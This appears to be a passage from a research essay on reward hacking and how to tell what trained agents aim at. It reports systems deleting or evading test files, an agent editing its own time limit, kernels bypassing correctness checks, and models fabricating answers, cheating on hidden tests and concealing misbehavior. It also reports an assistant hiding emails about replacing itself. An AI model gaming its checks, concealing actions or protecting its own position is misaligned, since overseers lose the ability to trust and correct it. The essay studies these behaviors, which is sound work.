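To find the cause of Robometer's error, Luo and colleagues scored the same images again with different instructions. With "pick up the cup", every score fell to almost zero. With "open the top drawer", executions that opened the middle drawer still scored 0.75, while those that opened the top one scored 0.60. Robometer's scores depended on the kind of task in the instruction but not on which drawer it named. *CRITICHACK* suggests adding training examples in which a robot does the same thing to another object in the scene. Robometer's mismatched examples came from different tasks, so the model could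 probably recognize most of them without learning which drawer an instruction meant. But RoboReward's training included near-miss instructions, and it too scored the middle drawer higher when the instruction named the top one, by 4.91 to 4.83 on its five-point scale. Near-miss examples may help only if they closely match the specific confusion.

Evaluators can also make errors that depend on how the instruction is worded. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) studies reward models that give the same robot recording contradictory scores when someone rephrases the instruction. A better camera wouldn't fix this either, because the recording stays the same.

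### Changing what the score depends on

If wrong-object failures grew because of the score they earned, they should stop growing when they no longer earn it. Luo and colleagues removed that part of the score and left Robometer unchanged. After each execution, they restored the simulator state for each of the eight images Robometer receives, put every object the instruction didn't name back where it had started, and rendered the images again for Robometer to score. If the arm had pulled out the upper drawer, the new images showed that drawer in its original position. The new images showed what had happened less accurately than the originals, but their scores followed the actual outcome more closely.

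On the starting policy's executions, the mean score of wrong-object failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall mean of 0.27, while that of successes fell only from 0.64 to 0.61. With the same simplification and β = 0.5 as before, the formula predicts that wrong-object failures would fall from 14 to about 11 percent. After training, they were at 16 percent, an increase no larger than under true completion. Success rose by 14.1 points, also about the same as under completion. In the stacking placement where Robometer had produced 69 percent decoy stacks, three policies trained on the re-rendered score made none and stacked the right cube in 82 percent of attempts. On the physical arm, policies trained on the re-rendered score opened the wrong drawer in 10.8 percent of trials, though these trials came after the others and not in the same random order.

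Another control rules out the rendering itself as the cause. When the researchers rendered the final state again without putting anything back, wrong-object behavior grew on both tasks, with 47 to 91 decoy stacks in 128 attempts. They also tried giving zero reward whenever an unnamed object moved by more than a millimeter. This failed on the drawer task, where training reduced successes to 25, because the starting policy had nudged another drawer in 85 of its 88 successes.

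Another repair changed the score instead of the images. The researchers trained a small classifier on simulator records of success and multiplied Robometer's score by the classifier's estimate. From the second starting policy, this raised success by 15.5 points and left wrong-object failures roughly unchanged. This repair needs records of true outcomes for training, whereas re-rendering needs only a simulator that can put objects back.

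These results also suggest a quick test for any new reward model. A team runs the starting policy a few hundred times, labels the outcomes and checks whether a wrong outcome scores higher than the outcomes it competes with. The test predicted the result correctly in all nine main comparisons, and the researchers made seven of those predictions before training. But it covers only the wrong outcomes that somebody thought to label. It also can't predict an exploit that the starting policy never produces, because p₀(c) is then zero and the formula leaves it at zero whatever its score. Such an exploit can still emerge during training, as probably happened in the experiments by Schroeder and colleagues, whose robots started with random movements.

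## Judging agents that know about the instrument: timers and test programs

The robots trained on Robometer's scores had no access to Robometer, and its scores affected them only through training updates. An agent that writes software, by contrast, may be able to read, edit or delete the program that tests its work, which is often a file on the same computer. Some systems have exploited their tests without any knowledge of them, so a similar exploit by a software-writing agent doesn't by itself show that the agent was after the score, though people tend to conclude that it was.

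### Repairs that passed the tests

GenProg repairs faulty programs by evolutionary search. It makes variants of a program by deleting, copying or reordering lines of code, tests them, and breeds from those that pass the most tests. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory tried it on a buggy sorting program, using tests that checked whether the output was in order. Lehman and colleagues report that GenProg made the program always return an empty list, which passed because it has no numbers out of order. The tests measured order correctly, but nobody had specified that the output must contain the same numbers as the input, so this is a case of a wrong goal.

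Weimer (2013), one of GenProg's creators, described more cases in a conference talk, *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms*. In one, GenProg had to close a security hole in the part of a web server that receives data from visitors. With five tests, GenProg removed that part altogether, but after the team added a sixth, it produced a good repair. In another case, the tests limited processor time to catch endless loops, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever. A sleeping program uses no processor time, so it never reached the limit.

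The best-known case involves interference with the evaluator. The tests compared a program's output with the correct output, stored in a text file. Weimer describes GenProg's solution as deleting that file and outputting nothing, so the test presumably found no difference. In Lehman and colleagues' version, many perfect scores suddenly appeared after several generations because one program had deleted the target files, and the test then gave full marks to that program and all its peers. They don't say the system was GenProg. The two accounts aren't independent, since Weimer co-wrote both.

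If all the peers also got full marks, the deletion gave the program no advantage over them, so breeding would not have favored it. The case therefore shows that a random change can disable an evaluator, but it is poor evidence that the search selected for disabling it. Neither account suggests that these programs could recognize a test, whereas Ofria's digital organisms evolved to stop copying when they received the test's fixed inputs.

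Weimer advises people who write tests to ask whether an empty program, an endless loop or a program that always crashes could pass. With the programming language PHP, a program that crashed every time did count as a success, because GenProg's software and PHP's own test software read the operating system's error codes differently.

### Fifty-five repairs, two of them correct

GenProg's creators reported that it had fixed 55 of 105 defects in real programs. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) rechecked the repairs. For 37 of the 55 defects, no reported repair gave the right output even on the test inputs. Some tests had checked only whether the program exited with the code for "no error", not whether its output was right. The other 18 defects had a repair that gave the right output on the test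 inputs, but GenProg had repaired only 2 defects correctly. Of the 110 repairs that gave the right output on the test inputs, 104 amounted to a single deletion of functionality.

To test how much GenProg's search contributed, Qi and colleagues built Kali, a system that can only remove functionality. Kali found passing repairs for 27 defects and correct ones for 3, so it did at least as well as GenProg. GenProg's search probably contributed little because most defects came with a single failing test. The faulty program already passed every other test, so the search had no partial improvements to build on. Qi and colleagues note that a search like this easily becomes random. They also reran the searches that had produced wrong repairs, using corrected tests and new ones that exposed the errors. GenProg then produced no repairs, which is good evidence that its earlier successes depended on the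 weak tests.

In their retrospective *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair*, GenProg's creators Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) accept that tests are only a partial stand-in for correctness, but they dispute that deleting functionality always makes a repair bad. One repair they describe limited a program to 127 kinds of request, when only 30 kinds existed. Another closed a security hole in a web server's software by disabling one rarely used function, and a replay of past requests found no statistically significant change in the replies. Whether these repairs count as successes depends on what the owners wanted, as it did in Q*bert. But this defense doesn't cover the 37 defects whose repairs failed on the tests' own inputs.

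### Sakana AI's fast code

Sakana AI has reported exploits by two systems built on language models. One of them, The AI Scientist, writes and runs machine-learning experiments. According to the company's account, quoted in *Research AI model unexpectedly modified its own code to extend runtime* (2024), when experiments exceeded the time limit, the system sometimes tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. Unlike GenProg's sleeping programs, it tried to change the limit. The quoted account doesn't include the system's reasoning. Programmers often raise the limit when a job runs out of time, so the system could simply have learned this habit from human-written code.

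The other system, the AI CUDA Engineer, writes kernels, which are small programs that run on graphics chips. Sakana AI claimed that its kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as the same operations in PyTorch, a common machine-learning library. In February 2025 the company admitted a fault and said it was revising its paper and results. Its statement, quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, says the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that "in a number of cases" let it avoid the correctness check. A kernel that avoids this check can be extremely fast because it doesn't have to be correct. The system had also found other exploits in the benchmark's tasks.

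In its statement, the company didn't say how much of the claimed speed came from these faults. Its later paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), gives a better idea of the size. A kernel-writing system achieved an average speed-up of 3.13 times on 200 tasks from the benchmark KernelBench, but only 1.49 times when the tasks with known loopholes were excluded. Some kernels had achieved fake speed-ups of 50 to 120 times. This system is newer than the one from February, so 1.49 is not a corrected version of the original claim.

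A few bad tasks are enough to cause a difference of this size. If 40 of the 200 tasks had loopholes and the averages are simple means, those 40 tasks would need an average speed-up x such that

(40 · x + 160 · 1.49) / 200 = 3.13

which gives x ≈ 9.7. The loopholes included correct answers that were very small numbers. Lange and colleagues accept a kernel if its results are within 0.00001 of the correct ones. If every correct result is smaller than that, a kernel that does no calculation and returns zeros would pass. Other tasks had outputs that hardly varied, so a kernel could return a fixed answer, or used an inefficient PyTorch program as the baseline.

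It is hard to say which part of such a system is responsible for the exploit. In each round, Lange and colleagues' program asks several language models for new kernels and shows them up to five earlier ones, ordered from slowest to fastest. The language models themselves don't change between rounds. A kernel that skips the check is recorded as fast and correct, so it can reappear as the best example, and a model may then copy its trick without working out why it was fast. The outer program selects for measured speed much as evolutionary search does, but its new kernels come from models with far more knowledge to draw on than GenProg, which makes random changes.

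Because the search ranks kernels by measured speed, exploits tend to collect at the top of the ranking. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) describes how another group screened for them when comparing its own kernels with Sakana AI's archive of about 30,000. For each problem, the group started with the fastest supposedly correct kernel, rejected it if it gamed the task, and went on to the next fastest.

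### Models that read the test

In June 2025 METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, reported on language models that exploited their tests. One agent, asked to speed up a program, altered the timing instead. METR found that the models recognized that users didn't want this. The report mainly concerned o3, an OpenAI model, so we can't infer from it how common such behavior was across models.

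*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* covers more models, all from 2025 or earlier. In one of its eight settings, a model has to complete several written tasks and save its answers. The user says that a program called reward.py will check them. One task file is empty, and the program checks only that every task has an answer in the right format. In one run, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 found that the article it was supposed to summarize was missing, read the checking program, and made up a summary in the required format.

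The same study tests whether training raised the rate of such exploits by comparing four pairs of models. In each pair, developers had made the second model from the first with reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, including math and coding problems. The second model exploited the settings more often in every pair, by 32 to 170 percent. This is weaker evidence than the drawer experiment by Luo and colleagues, because no comparison model received the same training with faultless tests. The researchers say they can't tell whether the training rewarded exploits or only taught a style of reasoning that leads to them. Some of the weaker models also couldn't complete the harder settings, so they couldn't have exploited them.

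### Eleven hours or 270

A model's score can change greatly depending on whether evaluators count exploits. METR measures a model by its 50 percent time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same software. METR defines cheating as improving a score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. On one task, the model put code into its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

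| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, but the share of runs with cheating need not be that large. Suppose a model's success rate falls by 5 percentage points each time the task length doubles. Adding 5 points to its success rate at every length would then double its time horizon. A factor of 24 is about 4.6 doublings, so it takes only

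4.6 · 5 = 23 percentage points

of additional successes. These numbers are only an illustration, since METR's post doesn't give the share of runs with cheating. They show why a slowly falling success rate makes the time horizon so sensitive to the treatment of doubtful runs.

METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the tasks take people between a few minutes and a day, so a horizon of 270 hours is far beyond the longest task. Leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the long tasks, presumably because the model cheated in every attempt at them. Counting the cheating attempts as failures gives a figure that is too high if METR missed some of the cheating, and too low if the model could have done some of those tasks honestly.

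OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says this did not change its conclusions. METR also believes prompts and exact task wording affect how often a model cheats, so another test might have produced a different gap. NIST, the US standards institute, advises evaluators to look for loopholes in their tasks, partly because models may have learned in training to exploit them.

### Stated reasoning

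Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, and this record can contain signs that an exploit was planned. No such record exists for the robot hand or the evolved radio. After OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to find out how their test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

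Reasoning that mentions the scorer shows that the model had information about it and could have used that information, but it is weaker evidence that the information caused the action. In the 2026 study, models with additional reinforcement learning wrote more often about facts that made an exploit possible, for example, that a made-up answer would still score well. The researchers couldn't tell whether these models thought about such facts more or only wrote them down more.

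The two Claude models, Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4, had their highest or joint-highest exploit rates when the researchers switched reasoning off. If written reasoning led to the exploits, those rates should have fallen. All the models exploited more with high than with low reasoning effort, but the uncertainty ranges overlapped in three of six cases. Some exploits therefore don't need written reasoning, and a model may write a plan for something it would have done anyway.

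A lack of incriminating reasoning is also hard to interpret. Most of the companies show only a summary of their models' reasoning or none of it. Training can also change what a model writes. METR considers it a good sign that OpenAI doesn't train models against their written reasoning, because doing so would pressure them to conceal their intentions. If a company did penalize incriminating reasoning, we would expect fewer admissions even if the exploits continued.

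A plain statement such as "I need the check to pass" also doesn't show which link of the chain the model is aiming at. The model could be trying to pass the check, to get the score that follows, or to satisfy a user who it thinks will be happy once the check passes.

### Choice among known options

An agent's choice of an exploit over an alternative it knows about is better evidence of what it tracks, because researchers can change the alternatives and count how often the agent still chooses the exploit. In one setting, a coding problem includes a test that expects a wrong answer, so only a wrong program can pass every test. A model that notices this can submit a correct program that fails the test, or give up if the researchers allow it.

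Giving models a way out often reduced the exploits. When the instructions in the data-entry setting told models to skip tasks they couldn't solve, the exploit rate fell to 7 percent for xAI's Grok 4 and below 3 percent for every other model. A model that invents a summary only when it isn't allowed to leave a gap might be trying to complete the form, and doesn't seem to pursue the score by every available means. The way out helped less with the faulty coding tests.

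Explicitly telling the models not to use an exploit reduced the exploit rate for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low, but it didn't eliminate exploits. Those that remained are less likely to come from misunderstanding the user. They could still come from habit, since a model can fail to follow an instruction without aiming at anything it forbids.

A model's choices can reveal a preference even when it writes no reasoning. In one setting, a customer-service model has to send each customer a link for rating its work. If the model cares about its rating, it should leave out the link more often for angry customers than for satisfied ones. The study subtracts the omission rate for satisfied customers from the rate for angry customers and counts a negative difference as zero.

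This calculation can produce a positive score by chance. Suppose a model forgets the link in 10 percent of conversations with either kind of customer, and the researchers run 100 conversations of each kind. The difference between the two rates then has a standard deviation of √(2 · 0.1 · 0.9 / 100), or about 4.2 percentage points. Because the calculation counts negative differences as zero, the average score is about 1.7 points, even though the model treats both kinds of customer the same. A larger difference could also arise because an angry conversation may end in a way that makes the link easy to forget.

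A setting with an email assistant has a more closely matched control. The assistant decides whether its user should read an email that recommends replacing either the assistant itself or the user's Slack assistant. The emails differ mainly in which assistant the user might replace, so hiding only the emails about replacing the email assistant is fairly good evidence that the model responds to its own standing. We still can't tell whether it aims to get a good rating, stay in use or spare the user an advertisement for something they already have.

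### Disavowal and concealment

METR found in 2025 that models recognize unwanted conduct, which rules out the innocent explanation that they didn't know what users wanted. GenProg couldn't have known, because it had no information about users. But a model that answers correctly when asked about its conduct may not have used that knowledge while working. The question draws attention to the user's wishes, which a long coding task may not do.

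Developers also train models to give answers that people approve of, so a model would probably disavow cheating whether it had aimed at the score or had only copied a trick from earlier code. We therefore can't use the disavowal to tell which it did. Even a sincere disavowal shows only that the model wasn't following the user's wishes, not what it was aiming at, if anything.

Concealment during the task is harder to explain away, because hiding an action makes sense mainly if someone might object to it. METR reports that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes concealed its misbehavior, and that OpenAI had shared incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence. METR published no transcripts of these incidents. They also don't show what the model was aiming at, because concealment would protect it from correction whatever its aim. METR finds it reassuring that OpenAI detected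 the behavior, and would worry more if future models showed much less of it, because they might have learned to evade detection. According to METR, a test before release couldn't settle whether they had, because that would take deep access to the company's internal systems.

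## Separating what training favoured from what the agent aims at

METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes hid its misbehavior, but hiding would have served almost any aim, so we can learn little from it about what the model aimed at. The robot hand is a simpler case of the same problem. We can infer that training favored hovering, but not what the finished policy aimed at, if it aimed at anything. Some researchers expect capable agents to pursue the reward or the measurement itself. Others think reward strengthens whatever came before it without becoming a goal, and others think training cannot choose between motives that produce the same behavior. Each view fits some of the cases but needs assumptions that other cases don't meet.

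### Pursuing the reward itself

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, imagine an agent with a "delusion box", a device between the world and the agent's senses that the agent can program to show it anything. No real computer could run this ideal agent, which considers every computable world that fits its observations so far and always takes the action with the highest expected sum of future utility. For a reinforcement-learning agent, they define utility as the reward it observes, a number between 0 and 1.

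Let p be the agent's confidence that the box exists, and let r̄ be the average reward it expects if the box exists but it doesn't use it. Programming the box to show a reward of 1 is worth at least p per step, because the agent gets 1 if the box exists and at least 0 if it doesn't. Leaving the box alone is worth at most p · r̄ + (1 − p), which generously assumes a perfect reward whenever there is no box. So the agent uses the box at the latest when

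p > p · r̄ + (1 − p), or p > 1 / (2 − r̄)

An agent that averages 0.5 without the box will use it once it is 67 percent sure the box exists, while an agent that averages 0.9 needs to be 91 percent sure. Ring and Orseau assume that exploration has made the agent confident enough.

They make similar arguments for two other agents. One recognizes its goal by its observations, so it can program the box to show the goal. The other tries to predict its observations, so it can program the box to make them predictable. Only an agent that seeks knowledge avoids constant use of the box, since it learns nothing from a display it programmed itself. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) objects that these arguments are not complete proofs. It proposes defining utility on the agent's model of the environment instead of on its observations, so the agent need not want the box.

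Ring and Orseau's result therefore depends on how they define the agent's utility, which they set to the observed reward. We don't know what plays that role in a trained policy. The update formula uses reward to change the policy's parameters, but nothing in the formula makes the policy calculate expected reward.

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that an advanced agent could come to pursue reward even if it had to learn its goal from experience. Suppose people send it a large reward when something in the world satisfies them. The agent may conclude that sending the reward was what satisfied them, and no observation can refute this.

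In the heating robot's case, every warm evening fits both the hypothesis that the owners want warm air and the hypothesis that they want points to be given. On the evening when the robot's arm covered the thermostat, a point arrived while the air was cold, which counts against the first hypothesis. No evening can count against the second, because any point that arrives confirms it. A robot that plans by the second hypothesis has a reason to take control of the points.

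The ambiguity is real, but the conclusion does not follow from it alone. A robot that takes both hypotheses seriously still has a reason to carry logs, because doing so serves both possible goals as long as it reliably earns points. Cohen's essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* counts six assumptions in the paper that, he says, together imply that a sufficiently advanced agent planning over the long term in an unknown environment would cause everyone to die.

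This view fits best where an agent knows about its evaluator and can plan. It would explain why GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code about the expected answer, and why the agents that broke into Hugging Face wanted to know how their scorer worked. It doesn't explain the evolved radio, whose ten transistors couldn't plan. To apply it to the robot hand, we would have to assume that a small network, which probably received only positions, had learned to predict people's approval. The hand also blocked the evaluators' view rather than altering its own inputs, as an agent with a delusion box would.

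Amodei and colleagues suggested attaching a delusion box to ordinary training environments to see what standard learning agents do with it. If the agents learned to use the box, this would show that training selects for using it, but not whether the agents were aiming at the reward it displayed.

### Reward as reinforcement

Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that a training update can strengthen only computations that actually ran. A policy that begins with random movements contains no computation that represents reward, so at first training cannot strengthen one. Simple rules such as "move the hand there" earn reward long before the policy could work out where reward comes from.

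Once a simple rule earns the reward reliably, the advantage A in the update formula is close to zero, so the policy hardly changes. Training would favor a more elaborate computation that aims at reward only if it earned noticeably more than the simple rule.

Selection for high scores explains the simplest cases with few assumptions. A breeding program that copied high scorers was enough to produce the evolved radio. In the drawer experiment, training made an existing mistake more frequent. Luo and colleagues roughly predicted the increase from the starting frequencies and scores, using a formula with no term for what a policy aims at.

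Turner argues that language models that exploit their tests only look like counterexamples. He distinguishes an AI that tries to increase the reward signal for its own sake, for example by overwriting the reward function, from one that finds an unintended solution, such as writing the expected test answers into a program. He argues that nearly all the observed cases are of the second kind. Anthropic's experiment gives him some support, since its models rarely rewrote their reward code, even after training that rewarded dishonesty. But other training may have discouraged tampering, in which case the low rate is weaker evidence of the models' aims.

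Turner has given up one of his original arguments. He had reasoned that reward-seeking could become a system's main goal only if it appeared early in training, when the system wouldn't yet have a concept of reward. But language models are trained on text about reward, and about AI systems that seek it, before reinforcement learning begins. If such a model sometimes reasons about how to get reward, training can strengthen that reasoning like any other. He now considers direct pursuit of reward more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that ordinary training won't produce it by itself.

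He has also said what would prove him wrong. An AI trained by ordinary reinforcement learning would have to choose getting more reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting more reward, in over 70 percent of cases and across many kinds of task. It would also have to try to influence the reward signal itself. This standard is strict, because an AI that aimed at reward but saw no way to tamper with it would try to pass its tests and never meet the last condition.

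### Several motives for one behavior

In a December 2025 essay on behavioral selection, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris ask which patterns of computation would cause their own survival in training. They describe a chain from an AI's actions to the score, the reward, the update and the AI's influence once people use it. A pattern can aim at any of the later links and still produce the behavior training favors most. It can also be a patchwork of narrower drives, such as pleasing the user and passing tests, that together produce the same behavior. Or it can be a "schemer", which seeks influence only as a means to some later goal.

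Aims close to the reward can be very hard to tell apart. Suppose a program checks an AI's work and computes a score, then sends one copy to the training algorithm and another to a log file. An AI that edits only the log file gains nothing in training. But an AI that aims at the checker's score raises both copies, so training favors it. An AI that aims at the logged number also does well in training, as long as raising the checker's score is its easiest way to raise that number.

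Aiming to pass the tests, to raise the logged reward, or to raise the reward used in the update leads to different behavior only when these can differ. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, a January 2026 post by Mallen, describes an AI that seeks the reward used in the update. If a bug let it overwrite that number, it would do so even if the tests failed and the logged reward were low. An AI that aimed at the log file or at passing the tests would have no reason to use the bug.

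The post adds further aims that fit training equally well. Simple reinforcement-learning methods strengthen an action in proportion to its return, the sum of later rewards:

G_t = r_t + γ · r_{t+1} + γ² · r_{t+2} + …

Here r_t is the reward at step t, and γ is a number up to 1 that gives later rewards less weight when it is below 1. Language models often receive a single reward at the end of a task. With γ = 1, every step then has the same return, so an AI that aims at the return on its current action behaves like one that aims at the reward for the whole task. If developers also graded individual steps, an AI that aims at the return on its current action might increase that return at the expense of other steps. Another AI might aim to be the version that the company deploys, and it would give up reward if collecting that reward might lead the company to replace it.

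This view can fit every case, so it doesn't help much in interpreting any particular one. It assumes that training has come close to the behavior that earns the most reward, but many models probably never try some of the exploits that would have earned more. An agent's inputs also limit what it could be aiming at. A robot hand that received only positions, for example, had no information from which to learn how the camera or the judges worked.

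The view does suggest why the hand and a language model might differ. Training reinforces an aim that works on every task more often than a habit that applies to only some. For a robot that learns one task, aiming at the judge's approval has no such advantage over moving the hand to the right place. A language model trained on many kinds of task, each with its own grader, could gain much more from predicting what graders reward.

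### Why a repair doesn't reveal the aim

We can write training as a procedure that takes a reward and an environment and produces a policy:

π = Train(reward, environment)

When developers fix a fault and train again, they obtain π′ = Train(repaired reward, repaired environment). Comparing π with π′ shows how the result of training depends on the reward. Luo and colleagues made this comparison when they trained copies of one starting policy on the original and the re-rendered scores. But the comparison doesn't show what π would have done in the repaired environment. Finding that out requires a frozen-policy test, in which researchers stop the updates, change the environment and watch what π does.

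Suppose one hand in the grasping scene aims at a convincing picture and another only has a habit of moving to a certain place. Once the white lines let people see the gap between hand and object, they stop choosing clips of either hand, and further training weakens hovering in both, so the end result doesn't distinguish them. The informative attempts would have been the first few after OpenAI added the lines, before new updates could change the policy, but OpenAI published nothing about them.

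A careful training comparison can show what training favoured without showing what the agent aims at. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, trained two small language models on arithmetic, film reviews and one-sentence news summaries. Some copies graded their own answers and received the grade as their reward. Others graded themselves but received a reward based on an external measure of accuracy, and a last group didn't grade itself.

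On summaries, the reward of self-rewarding copies of Llama-3.1-8B rose to about 0.95 while their accuracy stayed near 0.05. Copies that didn't grade themselves reached about 0.20 on both. The self-rewarding copies' grades exceeded their accuracy by about 0.92, compared with 0.55 for copies whose grades had no effect. The reward therefore accounts for about 0.37 of the inflation, and the rest is overconfidence that the models showed anyway.

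The result is good evidence that training selected for high grades. A model could produce it by expecting the grade to become its reward, or by learning to write a high number whenever someone asks for a grade. Africa and Ting compared only training conditions, which does not separate these two explanations. To do that, they could freeze the finished models, tell them that lower grades now earn more reward, and see whether the grades fall.

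A frozen-policy test can also mislead. If a policy doesn't respond to a change, the reason may be only that its inputs don't reveal the change. An unfamiliar scene may also disrupt the policy's behaviour, making it look as if the policy no longer pursues its goal. Researchers therefore need a neutral change of similar size for comparison, such as moving a lamp instead of the camera.

### A proposed experiment on the robot hand

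OpenAI published no frozen-policy test of the hand. The design below is a proposal, and the table contains predictions, not results.

The experimenters would rebuild the grasping task in a simulator, where a program can read whether the hand holds the object. Besides positions, the hand would receive the camera's position, the picture on the judge's screen, the judge's last choice and the current reward, because with positions alone it couldn't respond to most of the changes. Before the main training, it would practice closing its fingers on objects and predicting how its actions affect these inputs, to learn what it would need to pursue each possible aim.

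It would then train with a fixed camera and a judge who sees only the flat picture, until it hovered reliably. The object would be slippery, so that hovering was easier than grasping. A small penalty for leaving the starting position would give a hand with nothing to gain a reason to stay there. The experimenters would then stop all updates and make one change at a time:

- Moved camera: the camera now looks from the side, so the old hovering place no longer covers the object.
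- Recorded feed: the judge sees a recording of a successful grasp, while the camera continues to film the real scene.
- Hidden grasp: the object is now easy to hold, but a screen hides it from the camera. A second object in full view allows hovering only.
- Reward set high: the reward input shows the maximum whatever the hand does, while the judge still watches the live picture.

| Change | Aims at the grasp | Aims at the camera's image | Aims at the judge's approval | Aims at the reward | Has only a habitual motion |
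|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moved camera | Reaches for the object | Hovers on the new line of sight | Hovers on the new line of sight | Hovers on the new line of sight | Goes to the old place |
| Recorded feed | Reaches for the object | Hovers | Stays at the start | Stays at the start | Goes to the old place |
| Hidden grasp | Grasps behind the screen | Hovers in view | Hovers in view | Hovers in view | Goes to the old place |
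| Reward set high | Reaches for the object | Hovers | Hovers | Stays at the start | Goes to the old place |

No single change distinguishes all five possibilities. Moving the camera distinguishes a habit from an aim at the image, but the agent would move the same way whether it aimed at the image, the approval or the reward. Showing the judge a recorded feed distinguishes an aim at the image from an aim at approval, because what the camera currently shows no longer affects what the judge sees. Only holding the reward fixed distinguishes an aim at approval from an aim at reward.

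The old place must be defined relative to the object, because if the object moved during training, even a habit would probably follow it. The experimenters would also need to decide in advance how close to the line of sight counts as hovering. With 100 attempts in each condition, chance could produce a difference of up to about 14 percentage points between two rates near 50 percent. The experimenters should also repeat the whole training several times, because two runs with the same reward could produce policies with different aims.

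Teaching the hand how its actions affect the judge and the reward makes it easier for it to aim at them, so a positive result would show that such an aim can arise, but not that OpenAI's hand had it. For comparison, the experimenters could train a second hand that receives only positions. Moving the camera wouldn't change its inputs, so we can predict without running the test that it would behave as before.

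### Frozen policies in games

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin to random places after training, the agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, generally ignoring the coin.

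In these games the outcome was measured correctly and the reward was right, so the tests show how aims form rather than how agents exploit a sensor. Reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end always went together in training, just as warm air and a warm thermostat did for the heating robot. The coin and the right-hand end were in different places only in the test.

A character that runs to the right picks up many coins on the way, so counting coins isn't enough to tell what the agent aims at. *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up paper, reports that an agent with the standard training collected moved coins only 3.63 percentage points more often than a baseline. Another agent, which had also explored levels with moved coins but received no reward there, collected the coin in 71.70 percent of 50,000 levels, 16.20 points above the baseline. These figures put the baseline at about 55.5 percent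 and the standard agent at about 59. Without the baseline, that 59 percent might suggest that the standard agent went after the coin more than half the time. The paper adds that even the 3.63 points might come from skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues then tested whether their agent was running to the right or to the wall at the end of the level. They made the wall permeable, and the agent kept running right and went through it in all 114 cases where it reached the wall.

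As in hide-and-seek, training had also produced a critic that predicts future reward. The critic gave the highest value to positions just in front of the wall, and its predictions did not discernibly change when a coin was present. The policy didn't follow even these predictions, so we can't infer a policy's aims from its critic's predictions.

In another test, an agent that had learned to reach a yellow line in a maze had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89 percent of 102 cases, so color evidently mattered more than shape. In a different maze, an agent earned reward for opening chests, each of which required a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys. When the proportions were reversed, the agent collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless and collecting them only delayed the reward.

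The agent's key collecting is good evidence for Turner's view of simple agents. Reward had strengthened collecting keys because keys led to chests, and the policy kept collecting them when they no longer led to chests. An agent that aimed at reward and understood the game would have stopped. But the agents received only the game's picture, which didn't show the reward, so we can't draw conclusions from these tests about agents that know much more about their training.

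Langosco and colleagues also propose a formal way to tell an aim from a habit, by comparing how well two models predict an agent's path. The first treats the agent as pursuing some goal and averages its predictions over all the goals the agent might have. The second treats the agent as following a fixed rule and averages its predictions over many such rules. If the first model gives the path a higher probability, the agent counts as goal-directed.

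One test compared the goal description with the rule description on a small grid, using paths generated for the purpose. For a path to the place where the goal used to be, the negative logarithm of the probability was 14.1 under the goal description and 30 under the rule description, so the goal description made the path about 8 million (e^15.9) times more likely. For a policy that had memorized one route and got stuck when it started elsewhere, the values were 72 under the goal description and 69 under the rule description, so the rule description fitted better. The calculation quickly becomes impractical for larger environments. "Heading for a goal" here also includes heading for a fixed spot, so a hand that always moved to the same place beside the object might count as goal-directed without aiming at the picture or the judge.

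Changing the training levels shows which levels select for reaching the coin. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 percent of training levels, new agents ignored it much less often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by other researchers, reproduced the original result and found that training with coins spread over the rightmost 20 percent of the level was enough for agents to find coins anywhere. Researchers would not have learned from retraining alone that the original agent ran past coins.

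### Changing what a language model believes about its grader

Language models are harder to test because they may notice the test. If a prompt says that the grader wants one thing and the user wants another, the model may see the conflict as a trap. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which GPT-5.5 saw such a conflict as a trap and wrote its code the way the user preferred.

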